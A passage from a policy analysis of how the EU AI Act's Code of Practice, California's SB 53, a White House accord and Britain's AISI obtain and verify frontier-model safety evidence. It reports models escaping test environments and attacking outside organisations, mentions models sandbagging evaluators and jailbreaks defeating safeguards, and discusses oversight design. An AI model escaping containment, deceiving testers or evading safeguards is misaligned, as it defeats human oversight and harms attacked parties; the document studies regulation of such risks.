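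Article 55 does not say how long the testers should work, how skilled they should be or what they should write down. Those details are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years.

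The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act (European Commission, 2025, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they meet Article 55. Non-signatories have the same legal duties but must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

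Under Article 55, only a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a presumption of compliance. Companies may rely on the Code until such a standard exists. Martino Lena (2026) overstates the Code's weight in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* by writing that signing the Code creates this presumption. The Commission can still investigate a company that has signed, and it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

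### From the first evaluations to the Model Report

The safety chapter calls for two levels of testing. During development and after release, the company runs lighter, often automated evaluations at trigger points it chose and justified in advance. A trigger might be a certain amount of training, a new group of users or access to a new tool. These evaluations do not have to meet the chapter's quality standards, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

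Before releasing the model in the EU, the company must complete a full assessment. The company identifies the systemic risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It analyses each risk using model tests and other evidence, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.

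The developer also sets the threshold its own model has to meet, as in the safety case for misuse, but here it must justify that choice to a regulator. It usually defines tiers of capability, says which safeguards each tier requires, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or someone gets past the safeguards.

The company sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, in a Model Report. The report must include:

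- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored them
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out
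- any available reports from outside evaluators, and a description of the access and resources they had

This is close to a safety case, and the conditions in the first item are in effect a list of defeaters. The random samples let officials check the company's scoring, but five is very few. If the company mis-scored 10% of the answers, five samples would include at least one mis-scored answer only 41% of the time. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and thirty would raise the chance to 96%.

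The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, when the public may already have been using the model for three weeks. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

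### What counts as a good evaluation

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires the evaluations in the full assessment to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting, and external validity means that it is a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. To show external validity, a company might document how its test environment differs from real use.

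The testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers the company is worried about. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. The appendix mentions fine-tuning (further training) as one way to draw out abilities. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning exposed the model that the auditors had missed. If the company's case depends on its safeguards, it has to test them under attack and consider how likely they are to weaken later.

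Evaluation teams also need enough time, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. AISI had a few hours and then about two more days with Fable 5's final safeguards, while testers at a large European bank get at least 12 weeks.

Most red-team reports don't meet these standards, but a regulator still couldn't tell from one that did how likely the test was to find a vulnerability. The chapter's ways to show internal validity include statistical power, which is the chance that a test with a given number of trials will detect an effect of a given size. Statistical power doesn't account for attacks that nobody thought to try. The standards also rely heavily on the phrase "state of the art". This keeps them from going out of date, but a company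 and the AI Office could easily disagree about what the phrase required when a particular test was run.

### Outside evaluators and the "similarly safe" exemption

A company that follows the Code must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. One applies if the company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. It may then go ahead without an outside evaluation, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

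The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences, on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model that has been through the full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared, if the company knows that earlier model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

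The exemption means a company doesn't have to hire outside testers for every small variant of a tested model. But it has the same weakness as the FDA's comparison with a predicate device, which works in much the same way: the older model may never have been tested thoroughly. Capability benchmarks also provide little evidence about safeguards. Two versions of a model can get the same biology scores even though one is much easier to jailbreak, and a company that hasn't attacked the new version won't know about the difference. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

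The chapter also provides for outside testing after release. Unless the exemption applies, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators could therefore find and publish flaws that the company's chosen testers missed.

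### When a developer has to test again

Under Measure 7.6 of the safety chapter, a company has to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The examples are:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed or will change materially, for instance because of further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
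- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments show that the earlier evaluations were a poor guide to real use, or researchers have found materially better ways to test.

If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the changed model. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish both.

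Most retesting rules apply when the product changes. Under this measure, a newly published jailbreak may also require the company to reassess a model it has not changed. However, the company itself decides whether its justification still holds, and it has an interest in deciding that it does.

For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, which limits how long it can put off that judgment. It can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the current one is about as safe as a reference model on every risk, or if the model has not changed since the last report. Exempting unchanged models is a mistake, because attackers can learn to get around their safeguards.

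### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how developers prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. A regulator would learn little about most of these topics from a red-team report.

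Two incidents that summer gave the Commission a more specific reason to request information from developers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission says its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

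According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

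Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that the AI Act may not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, since it mentions risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission's argument would be stronger for any model that was already on sale when the incident occurred. If the exemption does apply, the AI Office may have no authority over some of the most dangerous tests that developers run.

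In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also mentioned stronger measures, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### How the Commission can test a model itself

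The European Commission can test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's tests. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the computers the model runs on. The Commission can ask for all the access that employees have, and more. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which should stop the developer from finding out which attacks they tried and training the model against those alone.

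The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it considers whether they have had a contract with the developer or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can block a model from the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings.

These powers are much stronger than those of most regulators in the earlier cases, but using them requires staff. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves.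 They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. This seems a fair criticism, since the AI Office can re-run a developer's tests but may seldom have the people to do so.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote that it filled a gap left by Congress. The law's main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's computing threshold.

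Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

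SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. This definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, one at a time, so a developer could comply fully without publishing any evidence about that danger.

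California's SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but people may be seriously harmed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce better evidence for later laws. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

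So far, SB 53 does much more to support trust than verification. A developer must disclose whether outsiders tested its model, but it can comply by saying that nobody did. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may know things an auditor would miss, but they can only reveal flaws that somebody inside the company has noticed. Singer and colleagues also think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and should ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

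### The White House accord and Britain's missing duty

The US federal government has no comparable law, although it used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

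The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. An audit of internal controls would resemble a SOC 2 report more than a red-team exercise. It could establish that a company reviews every model before release without establishing whether the reviewers would notice a dangerous one.

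Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testing bodies, but developers do not have to cooperate with it. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee report, *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, found that developers have no duty to provide safety evidence before releasing a model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. British officials who wanted AISI's evidence about the model therefore depended on the company's voluntary cooperation.

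| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | White House accord | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test evidence required | Documented evaluations and adversarial tests; under the Code, a full Model Report | Published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | An outside audit; standards for internal controls are still to come | None before release |
| Who tests | The developer and, under the Code, usually outside evaluators | The developer, which must disclose any outsiders' part | Auditors the company hires | AISI, if the developer agrees |
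| Who reads the evidence | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public; a state office receives incident reports and summaries on internal use | Not yet settled | AISI, for models it tests |
| What triggers a retest | Under the Code, material changes, incidents or better test methods, and often six months passing | A new or substantially modified model needs a new report | Not yet settled | Nothing in law |
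| If a claim proves false | A fine of up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher; possibly restriction or recall | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No penalty under the accord itself | No special penalty |

### When a safety claim proves false

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its obligations. It can also fine one that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. This may be one reason the AI Office sent formal requests to companies that had already handed over documents. The Commission's implementing rules also allow it to reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information.

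California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of sales, while the maximum penalty in the EU would be $600 million. Bad publicity would probably worry such a developer more than the Californian penalty. In the rest of the United States, a false public claim about safety could still break consumer law on deceptive practices, even if it concerned a voluntary commitment.

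These penalties for false statements do not cover every safeguard failure. Suppose a developer reports that red-teamers spent 1,000 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak, and a hobbyist finds one the next day. The report is still true, so the developer would face a penalty only if, for example, it had hidden an earlier jailbreak or claimed that its safeguards could not be beaten. The penalties therefore encourage developers to describe their tests narrowly and accurately. This is useful, but the regulator still has to work out what the narrow statement implies about safety.

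The EU's rules go a little further because a signatory to the Code has to justify its conclusion as well as report its tests. A weak justification may show that the company did not assess the risk properly, even if all its numbers are correct. Martino Lena thinks the Code still leaves too many judgments hidden. She cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which counts refusals as successes in tests of dangerous abilities. If the model completed 40 of 100 tasks, refused 30 and failed 30, its score would be 70%. This is cautious because a model that refuses a task may well be able to do it, but a developer that counted refusals as failures would report 40% for the same behaviour.

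She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of where such judgments arise, so that every developer has to state its choice. That would make submissions easier to compare with little effort. Someone would still have to repeat some of the tests to check whether the underlying results were right.

### Who is fit to check the developers

Most of these regimes rely, or will rely, on outsiders to check developers' claims, and people disagree about which outsiders are independent and skilled enough. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. But the developer normally chooses the evaluator, which encourages the same leniency seen among payment card scanning vendors.

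The AI Office wants to score evaluators on both qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts were generally positive but raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence. Public scores would make it harder for a developer to present a weak evaluator as a strong one. They would be even more useful if they included how many planted flaws each evaluator had found, because a doctorate or three years' experience is only indirect evidence of skill.

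Strict rules on independence can also exclude the people who know most. The Carnegie report lists where its contributors went afterwards. One of its writers is now at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, while another writer works for the Californian office that receives developers' incident reports. These moves suggest how small the field is, though they don't show that the report is biased. If the Commission refused every expert who had worked for any developer in the past year, it might have few left who could test the newest models. Its rules sensibly require it to consider such ties without automatically disqualifying the experts who have them.

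Access is the other main point of dispute. Some evaluators want to work inside the companies through embedded evaluations, which give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in the autumn, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs, Martino Lena reports. The AI Office will hold a workshop on the idea in January 2027.

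Embedded evaluators could see things that a visiting red team cannot, such as incident records or internal models that will never be released to customers. They could also watch a system as it changes, which would remove much of the point-in-time problem. But they may come to share the assumptions of the developer's staff, and the company may want to control what they publish. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the workshop raises both problems by asking whether evaluators should rotate, on what grounds a developer might redact a report, and whether the report should state that a redaction affects its conclusions. If a developer could remove findings without disclosing the removal, the evaluators' independence would have almost no value.

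Even a skilled, independent evaluator achieves little if the company ignores the results. Fable 5 is a poor guide to how companies respond, because the government forced the model off the market before Anthropic had fixed the bypass Amazon reported, leaving it unclear how quickly Anthropic would have acted on the report alone.

Under the Code, a developer has to say whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision to release a model, but it does not have to respond to each of their recommendations. Large European banks come closer to doing so, because they send their supervisors a remediation plan after a threat-led test. The AI Office has already asked developers what they do with outside recommendations. It could ask for the same kind of plan with every Model Report and check at the next update which repairs the developer has made.
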